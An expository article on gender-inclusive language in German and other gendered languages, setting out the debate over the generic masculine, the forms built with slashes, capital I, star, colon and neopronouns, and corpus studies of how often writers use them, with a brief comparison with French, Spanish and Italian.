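# Gender-inclusive language in German and other gendered languages, and how machines produce it

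## Grammatical gender and the generic masculine

Gender-inclusive language covers any wording meant to avoid the generic masculine, the use of a masculine noun or pronoun for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Many researchers call it gender-fair language. It matters most in languages such as German, French and Spanish, where nouns have a grammatical gender and most nouns for people have a masculine and a feminine form. A German head teacher who writes to "alle Lehrer" (all teachers) uses the masculine plural, even if nine out of ten colleagues are women. Linguists have argued since the late 1970s over whether that word includes those women, and much of the case for newer forms depends on the answer.

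### The gender of nouns and the gender of people

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and a noun's class determines the form of the words that go with it. As Müller-Spitzer (2022) points out in *Zumutung, Herausforderung, Notwendigkeit?*, German has three classes (masculine, feminine and neuter), French and Spanish have two, and Finnish and Turkish have none. For nouns that name objects, the class has nothing to do with sex. The German word for mug is masculine ("der Becher"), the word for cup is feminine ("die Tasse") and the word for glass is neuter ("das Glas").

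A person's gender is a fact about that person and about society. In *Genus*, Diewald and Nübling (2022) also consider the gender contained in a word's meaning, which people easily overlook. "Tante" (aunt) has "female" as part of its meaning, just as the English word does, although English nouns have no grammatical gender. "Mädchen" (girl) also means someone female, but the noun is neuter.

Diewald and Nübling argue that grammatical gender matches sex in almost all German words for people, against opponents of reform who often cite the neuter noun "Mädchen" (girl) as proof that the two are unrelated. In "der Angestellte" and "die Angestellte" (the employee), the article alone shows whether the person is a man or a woman. They attribute the mismatches to social judgement, since German has neuter words for girls and unmarried women, and feminine words for men whom speakers mock as unmanly, such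 as "die Memme" (the coward). "Mädchen" can also be explained by a grammatical rule, since all German diminutives are neuter, but that rule does not account for "die Memme" or for "das Weib", an old and now insulting word for a woman.

A noun's gender affects other words in the sentence through agreement, the rule that articles, adjectives, pronouns or participles take the gender of the noun they belong to. "Ein neuer Lehrer hat seinen Schlüssel vergessen" (a new teacher has forgotten his key) becomes "Eine neue Lehrerin hat ihren Schlüssel vergessen" if the teacher is a woman, with a different article, adjective, noun and possessive. In French, "Le nouveau directeur est arrivé" (the new director has arrived) becomes "La nouvelle directrice est arrivée", and only the verb "est" stays the same.

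The English sentence "The new director has arrived" can refer to a person of any gender. English has a few pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress", and it distinguishes "he" from "she", but most of its nouns for people have no gender, so writers who want to leave gender out mainly have to avoid gendered pronouns. German and French writers also have to deal with gendered nouns and the words that agree with them. The German plural is somewhat easier because its articles and adjectives do not show gender, so "die neuen Lehrer" and "die neuen Lehrerinnen" differ only in the noun. French adjectives and participles still show gender in the plural.

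### One word, two readings

"Lehrerinnen" always means women, while "Lehrer" can mean male teachers or teachers in general, and readers cannot tell which from the form of the word. Diewald and Nübling illustrate this with the sentence "In den Kitas fehlen Erzieher" (day-care centres are short of educators). "Erzieher" means educators in general if the next sentence is about too few qualified people applying, but it means men if the next sentence reports that men make up only about two per cent of the profession.

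The dispute concerns only nouns that have a feminine partner. Hardly anyone objects to "der Mensch" (the human being), which is grammatically masculine, because "Menschin" is not in ordinary use. Bross and Kurz (2024) tested nouns like this, such as "Gast" (guest), and masculine nouns inside compounds, such as "Lehrer" in "Lehrerzimmer" (staff room). Their data suggest that people read both kinds as fairly gender-neutral.

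### The case for the masculine as a neutral form

Linguists call one member of a pair of words unmarked when it can also serve as the general term for both. The usual example is "day", which includes the night in "the storm lasted four days" but excludes it in "by day and by night". Kalverkämper applied this reasoning to nouns for people in 1979, in a reply to Senta Trömel-Plötz, whose article the previous year had opened the German debate. On this view, "Lehrer" is the general term and "Lehrerin" the specific one, and the general term is not discriminatory.

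Peter Eisenberg (2022) gives the most developed form of the argument in *Weder geschlechtergerecht noch gendersensibel*. He argues that a noun denotes a set of things and that context determines how much of its meaning applies. "The linden by the well" refers to one particular tree, whereas "the linden yields a tasty honey" refers to the whole kind. Words for people work in the same way. When "Lehrer" refers to a particular man, the feature "male" can be present, but when it refers to teachers in general, the feature drops out. "Lehrerin" always keeps the feature "female". Eisenberg accepts that people can use "Lehrer" to mean men, but rejects the claim that they can use it in no other way. In his view, laboratory studies of readers show only that the word can mean men, which nobody disputes. He concludes that the generic masculine is the simplest and most flexible way to avoid discrimination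 by sex in German.

Some experimental and historical work also supports the existence of a generic masculine. In *Wie generisch ist das generische Maskulinum?*, Trutkowski (2018) tested nouns that follow "to be", as in "Hans und Maria sind Lehrer" (Hans and Maria are teachers). Masculine nouns applied more widely there than feminine or neuter ones, which she takes as confirmation that a generic masculine exists. Trutkowski and Weiß argue that the reading of the masculine as "non-sex" also has a historical basis. They sensibly rely on words for roles that were always open to women, because old texts about mayors or judges refer to men for reasons unrelated to grammar.

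Dictionaries have become part of the dispute. The 2015 edition of the *Duden*, the best-known German dictionary, defined "Arzt" (doctor) as "jemand, der" (someone who) is licensed to treat the sick (Wolf 2021). The online *Duden* now first defines "Lehrer" (teacher) as a male person who teaches at a school. Eisenberg says its editors have treated some 11,000 other masculine nouns in the same way, and he regards this as deliberate misinformation.

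### The case against

Diewald (2018), in *Zur Diskussion*, disputes the claim of neutrality on three grounds: what the words mean in present-day German, the history of the language, and empirical research on how people use and process it. To test meaning, she puts a name in front of the noun. "Kurt ist ein eloquenter Redner" (Kurt is an eloquent speaker) is fine, but "Anna ist ein eloquenter Redner" sounds wrong. With "Person", "Star" or "Kind" (child), either name works. These are true umbrella terms that cover both members of a pair, as "Kind" covers "Junge" and "Mädchen" (boy and girl) and "Pferd" (horse) covers "Hengst" and "Stute" (stallion and mare). "Redner" is itself one half of a pair with "Rednerin", so it carries the feature "male" just as "Rednerin" carries "female".

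The weak point of this argument is that Diewald rules out by definition that a noun belonging to a pair can also be an umbrella term. Defenders of the generic masculine say that some nouns are both, and German has examples outside words for people. "Hund" means any dog but also, in contrast to "Hündin", a male dog. The two sides also test different sentences. A singular noun with an article, applied to a named woman, invites the male reading far more than a plural applied to Hans and Maria together. Both results can be right, and then neither settles what "Lehrer" means in general.

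The two camps even disagree about the ending "-er". Eisenberg takes it to mean "person", so that a "Lehrer" is a person who teaches. Diewald and Nübling list it as a suffix for "male", as in "Witwe" and "Witwer" (widow and widower) or "Hexe" and "Hexer" (witch and warlock), where it plainly adds only that meaning. But "Lehrerin" (female teacher) also contains "-er", and there it does not mean "male". The ending seems to have different meanings in different words.

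Being the basic form is evidently not enough to make a word generic. "Witwe" (widow) is the shorter, basic form from which "Witwer" (widower) is derived, yet nobody uses "Witwen" for widows and widowers together. Müller-Spitzer remarks that no one has ever asked for a bridegroom to be called "Braut" (bride).

She also doubts that the generic masculine is as old as its defenders suppose. Gottsched's grammar of 1748 assigned masculine nouns to the offices and titles of men and feminine nouns to those of women, with forms such as "Doctorinn" and "Hauptmanninn" (a woman captain). In earlier centuries public speakers mostly addressed men, so the question of whether a masculine noun also covered women seldom came up, and old texts often leave it unclear. She thinks the generic use probably became customary only after the Second World War, as women entered more roles. She adds that even if the custom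 were ancient, it would not follow that Germans should keep it.

Another objection is that the generic masculine is unfair to the reader. Diewald and Nübling point out that a masculine noun always addresses men, whereas a woman has to work out from the context whether it also means her, and may wrongly include or exclude herself. Luise Pusch, who founded German feminist linguistics with Trömel-Plötz, objected that 99 female citizens and one male citizen make 100 "Staatsbürger" (masculine) in German (quoted in Castillo Díaz 2003, *Der Genus/Sexus-Konflikt und das generische Maskulinum in der deutschen Gegenwartssprache*). Nübling (2018) calls the generic masculine a fiction because in more than a dozen studies it mostly brought men to mind.

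### How writers use it

Both sides tend to argue from single well-chosen words, and a count of real usage makes that look risky. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, drew a random sample of texts from a German news agency and three magazines, published between 2006 and 2020. Two trained annotators read whole texts and decided, for 21 nouns, whether each occurrence referred to men, to women or to people regardless of gender. The analysis rests on the 6,195 occurrences on which they agreed. Some of the results for masculine forms:

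| Noun | Masculine occurrences | Share that is generic |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger (citizen) | 283 | 99% |
| Mitarbeiter (employee) | 529 | 90% |
| Lehrer (teacher) | 422 | 80% |
| Künstler (artist) | 202 | 63% |
| Chef (boss) | 356 | 41% |
| Präsident (president) | 310 | 3% |
| Leiter (head, manager) | 171 | 1% |

Writers therefore do use the masculine generically, at least in the press. "Bürger" is almost always generic, while "Präsident" nearly always refers to a man. Generic uses are also mostly plural. The figures are based on annotators' judgments of what writers meant, so they don't show what ordinary readers have in mind.

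Only 184 of the 2,862 generic masculines, about six per cent, appeared in statements about a whole class of people, such as "artists see the world through a different lens". The rest referred to people in other ways, for instance to a particular group that included women. Eisenberg's argument from lindens, that "Lehrer" loses its maleness in statements about teachers as such, does not cover these other cases. The term "generic masculine" obscures the difference, because linguists also use "generic" for statements about a class.

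Müller-Spitzer and colleagues suggest that an explicit form such as "Präsidentin oder Präsident" may be needed most where the masculine usually means a man, since it has to override that habitual reading. But they note that writers use inclusive forms mainly for words like "Bürger", which are already normally read as general.

### Visibility or neutrality

Reformers have different aims. Schuetze divides the strategies for German into those that "engender", by naming women alongside men, those that "degender", by choosing words that show no gender, and those that reinterpret gender or "exit" from it by other means. Pusch uses her sum about the citizens to complain that women are invisible, and the remedy for that is to mention them. Someone who considers a teacher's gender irrelevant will instead want a sentence that doesn't show it. Pusch saw the attraction of both approaches. In 1980 she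 proposed abolishing the feminine ending "-in", so that a woman would be "die Professor". Because she expected people to refuse, she argued instead for a more visible form, with a capital I inside the word.

The paired form, which names the feminine and the masculine in full, as in "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer", makes women visible but not non-binary people, whose gender is neither simply male nor simply female. Diewald and Nübling note that German has hardly any words for non-binary people. In a paired form they are at best implied, as women are in the generic masculine. The paired form also makes a sentence less neutral by adding more gender to it. Eisenberg objects to it partly for this reason, saying that its repetition makes texts long, monotonous and fixated on sex.

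Neutral rewording, such as "Lehrkräfte" (teaching staff), excludes no gender but makes none visible either, so a reader who pictures a man at the word "manager" may continue to do so. Forms with a sign inside the word, such as the gender star in "Lehrer*innen", are meant to make all genders visible, but the sign also draws attention to gender.

Research on the wider effects of language does not settle whether neutral wording or making women visible should take priority. Müller-Spitzer describes a study of more than 4,000 languages, spoken by 99 per cent of the world's population, in which grammatical gender was associated with lower employment among women. She considers it an open question whether language shapes society or society shapes language, and whether making women visible might help as much as the neutral wording that the finding seems to favour.

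Software that writes German or French has to make the same choices. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making one such prediction after another. A model trained on text where "Präsident" nearly always means a man and "Bürger" nearly always means everyone will therefore tend to use the words in the same way.

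## How the German forms are built

"Ein guter Arzt hört seinen Patienten zu" means "A good doctor listens to his patients". To take the generic masculine out of this sentence, a writer has to change or remove five of its seven words. If the doctor and the patients are all women, it becomes "Eine gute Ärztin hört ihren Patientinnen zu", and only "hört" and "zu", from the verb "zuhören" (to listen to), stay the same.

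The five words change in different ways. The article and the adjective take different endings, so "ein guter" becomes "eine gute". "Arzt" becomes "Ärztin", with the suffix "-in" and a changed vowel. "Seinen" (his) is replaced by a different word, "ihren" (her). "Patienten" is in the dative, as "zuhören" requires, and its "-en" is a masculine plural ending that "Patientinnen" lacks. Trutkowski (2024), in slides for a talk in Leipzig, says that German adjectives and pronouns generally show gender by inflection, while nouns show it by an added suffix. She argues that inclusive word forms are linguistically problematic far more often than people suppose, though not in the plural, where German has no gender. The test sentence is therefore a hard case because it is singular.

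### The paired form and the slash

The paired form gives "Eine gute Ärztin oder ein guter Arzt hört ihren oder seinen Patientinnen und Patienten zu". It uses only ordinary German words with their proper endings, but it lengthens the sentence from seven words to fifteen. The plural, "Gute Ärztinnen und Ärzte hören ihren Patientinnen und Patienten zu", has only ten words, because the adjective does not show gender and "ihren" means "their".

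German speakers argued over words for women in public life long before anyone proposed a reform. In 1912 the Austrian satirist Karl Kraus wrote, in a piece headed "Die Abgeordnete" (the woman deputy), that women's rights campaigners might despair but the language sided with the man. Müller-Spitzer (2024) recalls the remark in *Shifting social norms*, an article on disputes over language in the German parliament. The paired form became a reform programme in the 1970s, when Trömel-Plötz and Pusch began criticising the masculine. It now meets little resistance. Ochs and Rüdiger (2025), in *Of stars and colons*, cite a 2023 poll by the broadcaster WDR in which it had the highest approval of all inclusive forms, and they note that many people don't notice it as inclusive language.

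The slash shortens the pair, so the test sentence becomes "Ein/e gute/r Arzt/Ärztin hört seinen/ihren Patienten/Patientinnen zu". It works well for nouns like "Lehrer", whose masculine form is the same in the singular and the plural, because a writer can attach the feminine ending directly, as in "Lehrer/-in" and "Lehrer/-innen". It fails for "Arzt" and "Patienten", because "Arzt/-in" would produce "Arztin" and "Patienten/-innen" would produce "Patienteninnen", so both forms of each noun have to be written in full. Even "Lehrer" is a problem in the dative plural, where the masculine form is "Lehrern" and "den Lehrer/-innen" leaves out the "n".

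Slashes have long been common in job advertisements, which consist largely of headings and set phrases. They work less well in running prose. Sabine Krome, in *Zwischen gesellschaftlichem Diskurs und Rechtschreibnormierung*, quotes an Austrian reading primer for young children with the line "Eine/r ist Zuhörer/in, der/die andere ist Vorleser/in" (one is the listener, the other reads aloud). Krome runs the office of the Council for German Orthography, which maintains the official spelling rules. She points out that the primer is difficult for children who are still learning to read, and that its spelling is wrong, since the rules require "Zuhörer/-in" with a hyphen. Some writers put the feminine ending in brackets instead, as in "Lehrer(in)".

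### The capital I

Historians usually credit Christoph Busch with the first use of the capital I, in the word "HörerInnen" (listeners) in a 1981 book about independent radio stations. The capital marks where the feminine ending begins and replaces the slash. The test sentence becomes "EinE guteR ÄrztIn hört seinen/ihren PatientInnen zu".

"ÄrztIn" contains the complete feminine form "Ärztin", but removing the ending leaves "Ärzt", which is not a German word; the masculine is "Arzt". "PatientInnen" also lacks the masculine plural ending "-en". The capital marks the feminine ending in "EinE" but the masculine one in "guteR". The possessives "seinen" and "ihren" have no common stem, so a capital cannot combine them and writers have to go back to the slash. In an all-capitals headline, "ÄRZTINNEN" could be either the inclusive form or the plain feminine.

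The capital I caused a political row in 1990, when the chair of the Free Democrats in the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia complained formally about motions in which the Greens had used it. The president of the parliament ruled that printed papers had to follow the *Duden* dictionary. The same year, the city government of Wiesbaden recommended the capital I for its own offices.

### Underscore, star and colon

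The slash and the capital I are abbreviations of "women and men". In 2003 Steffen Kitty Herrmann proposed the underscore, called the gender gap, which leaves a visible space between the masculine and feminine forms for people who are neither men nor women, as in "Ein_e gute_r Ärzt_in hört seinen_ihren Patient_innen zu". Some writers put the gap elsewhere in the word, as in Krome's example "We_lche Mita_rbeiterin" (which employee), so that it doesn't sit at the border between two genders.

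The gender star followed in 2009, when the translation scholars Beatrice Fischer and Michaela Wolf suggested it in a guide for university teaching as an alternative to the underscore. Universities in Potsdam, Berlin and Cologne recommended it between 2012 and 2014. The Green Party adopted it in 2015, and the Berlin state government has used it since 2017. Krome finds it in established newspapers and magazines only from 2015 on. The gender colon is the latest of the three. According to Ochs and Rüdiger, the left-wing Berlin daily *taz* was the first newspaper to use it, in 2016, and the other publications they examined did so only from 2020. At the end of 2018, Germany added the category "divers" to its civil status law for people who are neither male nor female, a legal counterpart to the new signs.

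With the star, the test sentence reads "Ein*e gute*r Ärzt*in hört seinen*ihren Patient*innen zu", and with the colon, "Ein:e gute:r Ärzt:in hört seinen:ihren Patient:innen zu". The three signs are grammatically interchangeable, so they cause problems in the same places.

The most obvious problem is the number of signs, four or five in a seven-word sentence, depending on how the writer handles the possessive. Krome quotes a 2010 report by the German news agency dpa that called the intersex artist Kromminga "ein_e spannende_r Künstler_in" (an exciting artist). The gaps don't all work the same way, since the letters after them make the word feminine in "ein_e" and "Künstler_in" but masculine in "spannende_r".

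In other cases the reader must replace letters instead of adding them. "The advice of a good doctor" is "der Rat eines guten Arztes" for a man and "der Rat einer guten Ärztin" for a woman. With the star it becomes "der Rat eines*r guten Ärzt*in". To get from "eines" to "einer", the reader has to delete the "s" before attaching the "r". The adjective "guten" is the same for both genders in the genitive, but the noun "Ärzt*in" lacks the masculine ending "-es" and has "Ä" where the masculine form has "A".

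The singular "Ärzt*in" gets the masculine stem wrong, because the masculine is "Arzt". Krome lists even the plural "Ärzt*innen" with a question mark and traces the fault to this singular. Some writers use "Arzt*in" instead, which keeps the masculine intact but turns the feminine "Ärztin" into "Arztin". Others write "Arzt*Ärztin", a paired form with a star in the middle. For writers who use the star, the plural is nearly always better when the sentence allows it, because the masculine plural "Ärzte" also has the "ä". "Gute Ärzt*innen hören ihren Patient*innen zu" needs only two stars and loses only the endings of "Ärzte" and "Patienten".

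Inclusive forms can also be used inside compounds. A consistent writer would change "Arztpraxis" (doctor's surgery) to "Ärzt*innenpraxis" and "Patientenakte" (patient's file) to "Patient*innenakte", just as users of the capital I wrote "MitarbeiterInnenbüro" (staff office). Bross and Kurz found that people read a masculine noun inside a compound as fairly neutral, which is a reason to leave such words unchanged. Critics use absurd examples to suggest that reform would abolish the rules of grammar and spelling. Krome mentions one of these, "Bürgerinnensteig", a mock feminine of "Bürgersteig" (pavement).

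Enthusiasm for inclusive forms sometimes leads to errors, though. A 2019 guide from the city of Freiburg called the city administration the "zweitgrößte Arbeitgeber_in" (second-largest employer) in town. An administration has no gender identity for the underscore to include, and as Krome observes, the adjective is in its feminine form anyway.

### Choosing a sign, and saying it aloud

Since the grammar is the same, writers choose between the signs for other reasons. Ochs and Rüdiger describe the usual interpretations. The star can serve as a placeholder, as in computer searches, where it stands for any string of characters, and its rays can suggest many genders spreading out from a centre. The underscore can stand for a gap still to be filled, or for a fluid passage between male and female. The colon has no comparable symbolism, which appeals to writers who want to include everyone without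 making a political statement. It is also less conspicuous because it is already an ordinary punctuation mark, and some writers prefer it because they expect screen readers to handle it better.

Link, in *Writing by principles*, sorts the German variants of "Lehrer" into neutral, binary and non-binary strategies, with "Lehrer/in" and "Lehrer(in)" in the binary group and "Lehrer:in" in the non-binary one. The colon is more inclusive than the slash only by convention, so readers have to know that its users intend it that way.

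Pusch, who argued for the capital I, objects to the star. She complained in 2019 that "Lehrer*innen" still makes women the second choice, since men get the stem and women get the suffix. By contrast, Ochs and Rüdiger report that queer respondents in Ronja Löhr's surveys found the generic masculine more acceptable than paired forms or the capital I. People who are neither men nor women may be excluded more plainly by a form that spells out "women and men" than by one that mentions neither.

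In speech, all three signs become a short pause before the ending, called a glottal stop, in which the vocal cords close for a moment and then release the vowel. German speakers regularly make this sound at the start of words that begin with a vowel, and inside words such as "beachten" (to heed), between "be" and "achten". They don't otherwise make it before a suffix. Speakers pause between "Lehrer" and "innen" in "Lehrer*innen", whereas in the ordinary feminine "Lehrerinnen" the "r" runs straight into the "i".

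In speech, only the pause distinguishes "Lehrer*innen" from "Lehrerinnen", which means women only, so the distinction is lost if the speaker rushes the pause or the listener misses it. The pause also works only before a vowel. "Ärzt*in" and "Patient*innen" are easy to say, but in "gute*r" the pause would come before a lone "r", and a speaker will more likely say "gute oder guter". A text that uses many gender signs in the singular can therefore be impossible to read aloud as written.

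### Neutral rewording

Neutral rewording uses words that German already has, so it has no inventor or date of origin. A writer might reword the test sentence as "Wer andere ärztlich gut behandelt, hört ihnen zu" (whoever gives others good medical treatment listens to them). No word in this version indicates anyone's gender, but it also no longer names the doctor or the patients, so the reader must infer them from the verb.

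Keeping a noun for the doctor is harder. German has epicene nouns, which have one form for all genders, such as "die Person", "der Mensch" and "das Kind" (child), but none that means exactly "doctor". "Eine gute medizinische Fachkraft hört den Behandelten zu" uses "Fachkraft" (qualified worker), a feminine noun for people of any gender, but the term also covers nurses. If the writer replaces "den" with a possessive, it has to be "ihren", which agrees with "Fachkraft" and looks the same as "her".

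Participles are the best-known device. "Studierende" (those studying) has replaced "Studenten" at many universities, and on the same pattern "Behandelnde" (those giving treatment) can stand for doctors and "Behandelte" (those receiving it) for patients. "Gute Behandelnde hören den Behandelten zu" is entirely neutral but easy to misread. However, participles are neutral only in the plural. In the singular, the writer must again choose the masculine "ein guter Behandelnder", the feminine "eine gute Behandelnde" or both. A university rule that uses "der Studierende" keeps the generic masculine and changes only the noun. Krome quotes the linguist Rüdiger Harnisch's warning that the masculine may return in this way.

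Often the simplest solution is to turn the noun into an adjective. "The advice of a good doctor", which needed two stars above, becomes "guter ärztlicher Rat" (good medical advice). Officials also use the passive, which turns an order to "der Bearbeiter" (the person handling the case) to meet a deadline into a request that names nobody. Krome lists this removal of people from the text as a disadvantage, and it matters more in a letter or a contract than in a news report. Shortened words such as "Azubi" (trainee) avoid the feminine suffix, but the singular article still shows gender, as in "der Azubi" or "die Azubi".

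### Proposals for a fourth gender

The star, gap and colon combine existing masculine and feminine forms. Several proposals instead give German a new set of forms beside masculine, feminine and neuter. *Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024), a study of machine translation, treats these "neosystems" as one of four families of inclusive German. The other three are neutral rewording, signs that join masculine and feminine, and neutral characters or endings such as the "x" in "dix Lesx" (the reader).

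Pusch made an early, radical proposal to abolish the suffix "-in" and use the neuter for a person of unspecified gender. A male teacher would be "der Lehrer", a female teacher "die Lehrer", and a teacher of any gender "das Lehrer". The test sentence would then read "Ein gutes Arzt hört seinen Patienten zu". Only one letter differs from the original, because German uses "ein" and "sein" for both neuter and masculine nouns. This is the shortest solution, but it sounds like a mistake to most German speakers. The linguists Helga Kotthoff and Damaris Nübling doubt that such inventions are feasible, since they require deep changes to the grammar.

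The x-forms date from the 2010s and are associated with Humboldt University in Berlin, where activists wrote "Dix Studierx" for "the student" and "xs" for "his or her". A tabloid newspaper printed an example in 2014 under a headline about gender madness. With x-forms, the test sentence becomes "Einx gutx Arztx hört xs Patientxs zu". Speakers pronounce the ending "iks". The x removes the vowel problem, because there is no longer any "Ärztin" to accommodate, and the same ending is used for every word, but no word for a person looks like ordinary German.

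The "de-e" system, which the Verein für geschlechtsneutrales Deutsch (association for gender-neutral German) promotes, is named after the article "de" and the noun ending "-e". *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), which presents a set of German test sentences for language models, uses "de Tierarzte" (the vet) as its example. With the definite article, the test sentence starts "De gute Arzte hört ensen". The possessive "ensen" comes from the association's pronoun "en", which replaces "er" and "sie". The word for patients also needs a new plural form, or the writer can borrow "Patient*innen". "Arzte" keeps the whole stem of "Arzt", but differs from the ordinary plural "Ärzte" only by the two dots.

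Mewes and colleagues also test a mixed form, "dier Tierarzt*in". "Dier" merges "die" and "der" and replaces the awkward "der*die", while the noun keeps the star. With the pronoun "xier", the test sentence reads "Dier gute Arzt*in hört xiesen Patient*innen zu", which has one star in its singular forms instead of three.

Neopronouns are newly coined pronouns for people who are neither "he" nor "she". They serve a narrower purpose than a fourth gender, since a person may want others to use "xier" without wanting to change the word for doctor. The artist Illi Anna Heger developed the pronoun "sier", a fusion of "sie" and "er", and later "xier". According to the language advice of FAU, the university of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the change came after critics found that "sier" sounded too much like "sie". FAU also explains that the association chose "en", which rhymes with "wenn" rather than "zehn",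 because "er" and "es" also consist of an "e" and a consonant, and because it resembles "hen", the neutral pronoun of Swedish. "Dey", which Riley Alexis suggested in 2016, is modelled on English "they".

| | he | she | xier | en | dey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | er | sie | xier | en | dey |
| Accusative | ihn | sie | xien | en | dey or demm |
| Dative | ihm | ihr | xiem | em | denen or demm |
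| Possessive, before a feminine noun | seine | ihre | xiese | ense | deren |

The forms for "xier" and "en" are those Mewes and colleagues use. Those for "dey" come from Nonbinary Wiki's *Gender neutral language in German*, a volunteer-written reference page that lists more than a dozen sets. The oldest dated set there is the Sylvain conventions of 2008, which use "nin" for "he or she" and "din" as the article. "Deren" is the easiest possessive to learn because its ending never changes, whereas "xies" and "ens" take the same endings as "sein".

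Nonbinary Wiki considers "dey" the most widespread of these pronouns. The German versions of the video game *Starfield* and the series *Star Trek: Discovery* use it for non-binary characters, and a character in the German version of the children's series *City of Ghosts* uses "xier". Mewes and colleagues found no consensus on which pronoun goes with which nouns, so they accepted either "xier" or "en" after both "de Tierarzte" and "dier Tierarzt*in". A writer who wants a complete fourth gender therefore has to choose a system and explain it to the reader. Lardelli and colleagues left the new systems out of their tests because neutral rewording and signs like the star are the most common strategies and the ones professional translators are most likely to adopt.

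### How much of a text changes

The test sentence is a poor guide to ordinary prose, where most words don't refer to people. In *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*, Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a normal text a writer would have to change. They were responding to the common complaint, shared by Eisenberg, that inclusive German makes texts long and hard to read.

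The texts were dpa reports and magazine articles from before 2021, the year dpa announced that it would use more inclusive wording. The group later used the same kind of texts for its count of 21 nouns. Two research assistants marked every noun and pronoun that referred to a person, along with the articles and adjectives that depended on the nouns. For each marked word, they decided whether an inclusive version of the text would need a different form. Both assistants completed 261 texts, totaling 93,533 words.

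In one example, a dpa report from 2008 describes the once-powerful Social Democrats, in crisis under their leader Kurt Beck, and their traditionally weak Bavarian comrades. Under the rule, only "Sozialdemokraten" and "Genossen" (comrades) needed to change. "Parteichef" (party leader) could stay because it refers to a particular man, and all the adjectives could stay because they are plural.

On average, 9.45 per cent of the words were part of references to people, and 0.95 per cent of all words would have to change (0.73 per cent for dpa and 1.18 per cent for the magazines). Of the 887 words affected, 799 were nouns, all of them generic masculines. Articles and adjectives needed changing only 2.6 per cent of the time, and pronouns hardly ever. More than a third of the texts, 98 of 261, would need no changes.

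These results are evidence against the claim that inclusive German would disfigure the average news story. They are weaker evidence against the complaint about length, because the study counts the words that would change rather than the words a writer would add. Replacing all 799 nouns with paired forms would add two words for each noun and lengthen the texts by only about 1.7 per cent. Using the star would add no words.

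The true share is probably a little higher than one per cent, because the assistants agreed fully on only 78 per cent of the words that at least one of them had marked, and Müller-Spitzer and colleagues left the rest out. The one per cent is also not a reliable figure for German in general, because news stories are mostly about particular people and events. Examination rules, tenancy agreements and job descriptions set out what "the student", "the tenant" or "the applicant" must do, often in the singular, and will contain far more sentences like the one about the good doctor.

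Neutral rewording attracts so little attention partly because journalists were already using neutral words about as often as generic masculines, years before their agency had a policy on the matter. In the same count, epicene nouns such as "Person" and "Mensch" made up 27 per cent of all the nouns for people, and generic masculines made up 25 per cent.

### How often writers use each form

Ochs and Rüdiger searched 1.2 billion words from 15 newspapers, magazines and agencies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, published between 2015 and 2023. After removing false hits such as "LinkedIn", which has a capital I inside the word, they had about 250,000 forms with a slash, brackets, a capital I, an underscore, a star or a colon, or roughly one word in 5,000. The capital I was the most common of these forms until 2018, when the star overtook it. By 2022 and 2023 the colon was almost as common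 as the star, though the star's growth only slowed in 2023. The underscore was rare throughout.

One newspaper, *taz*, supplied 94 per cent of all the words with a star, colon or underscore. It had used the capital I heavily before switching to the new signs. *Brigitte*, a women's magazine with a far larger and less political readership, had barely used any sign before 2019 and then began using the non-binary ones. The increase remained statistically significant when Ochs and Rüdiger left *taz* out, so the new signs have spread beyond it, though from a very low level. Which sign is more common depends on the sample. Link's earlier study of six newspapers, which did not include *taz*, found the colon more often than the star.

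The slash is the only one of these signs that the spelling council accepts. Despite decades of official approval, journalists seldom used it until the news agency dpa changed its policy. In 2022 and 2023 "Autor/in" and "Autor/innen" (author, authors) appeared 25,680 times, almost certainly because dpa prints an author line with every report.

Ochs and Rüdiger then compared the signs with the ordinary forms of 131 common nouns. Of 9.8 million occurrences, 84.9 per cent were masculine and 13.8 per cent feminine. Signs meant for all genders accounted for 0.7 per cent and the binary short forms for 0.6 per cent. The differences between nouns are large:

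| Noun | Slash, brackets or capital I | Star, colon or underscore |
|---|---|---|
| Erzieher (preschool teacher) | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Mieter (tenant) | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Anwohner (local resident) | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Schüler (pupil) | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Leser (reader) | 1.8% | 3.5% |

For "Präsident", the two kinds together make up 0.01 per cent. Ochs and Rüdiger suggest that general nouns for unspecific groups take inclusive forms more readily than nouns that mostly refer to particular people. The press usually writes about tenants and pupils as groups, whereas a president is nearly always a particular person. "Kanzler" (chancellor) is one of only four nouns in the list with a feminine majority, at 63 per cent, because of Angela Merkel.

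The masculine figure of 84.9 per cent includes both references to men and generic uses, and no program could separate the two reliably, so these data cannot show how far inclusive forms have replaced the generic masculine. They also don't show how often journalists use paired forms such as "Schülerinnen und Schüler", because the count records each pair as one feminine and one masculine word. Paired forms may be becoming more common, since the masculine and feminine shares for "Schüler", "Leser" and "Künstler" (artist) have been moving closer together, as one would expect if journalists were using more pairs. Anica Waldendorf, who did count paired forms in five German newspapers, found that they were still the most common inclusive strategy in 2021, ahead of the star and the colon.

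## The forms in French, Spanish, Italian and other languages

"All the students are tired" is "Alle Studenten sind müde" in German, and a writer who uses the gender star has to change only "Studenten". The same sentence needs more changes in Romance languages such as French, Spanish and Italian.

| Language | Generic masculine | With a sign or new ending | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Alle Studenten sind müde | Alle Student*innen sind müde | 1 of 4 |
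| French | Tous les étudiants sont fatigués | Tou·tes les étudiant·es sont fatigué·es | 3 of 5 |
| Spanish | Todos los estudiantes están cansados | Todes les estudiantes están cansades | 3 of 5 |
| Italian | Tutti gli studenti sono stanchi | Tuttɜ lɜ studentɜ sono stanchɜ | 4 of 5 |

### Why the count differs

Italian marks gender in several places where German does not. In the German plural, the article "die" and the word "alle" ("all") are the same for women and men. German adjectives that follow the verb have no ending, even in the singular, so "müde" ("tired") fits anyone. *Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026), a study of translation from Italian into German, contrasts this with Italian, where a tired man is "stanco" and a tired woman is "stanca". Italian participles also change ("lui è stato" and "lei è stata", for "he was" and "she was"), and even the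 word for "nobody" has a feminine form, "nessuna". Italian also has different plural articles for men and women.

French falls in between. Its plural article "les" shows no gender, but "tous" and "fatigués" do. The Spanish count is low only because "estudiante" has one form for everyone. With "alumnos" (pupils), four of the five Spanish words would change, as in Italian.

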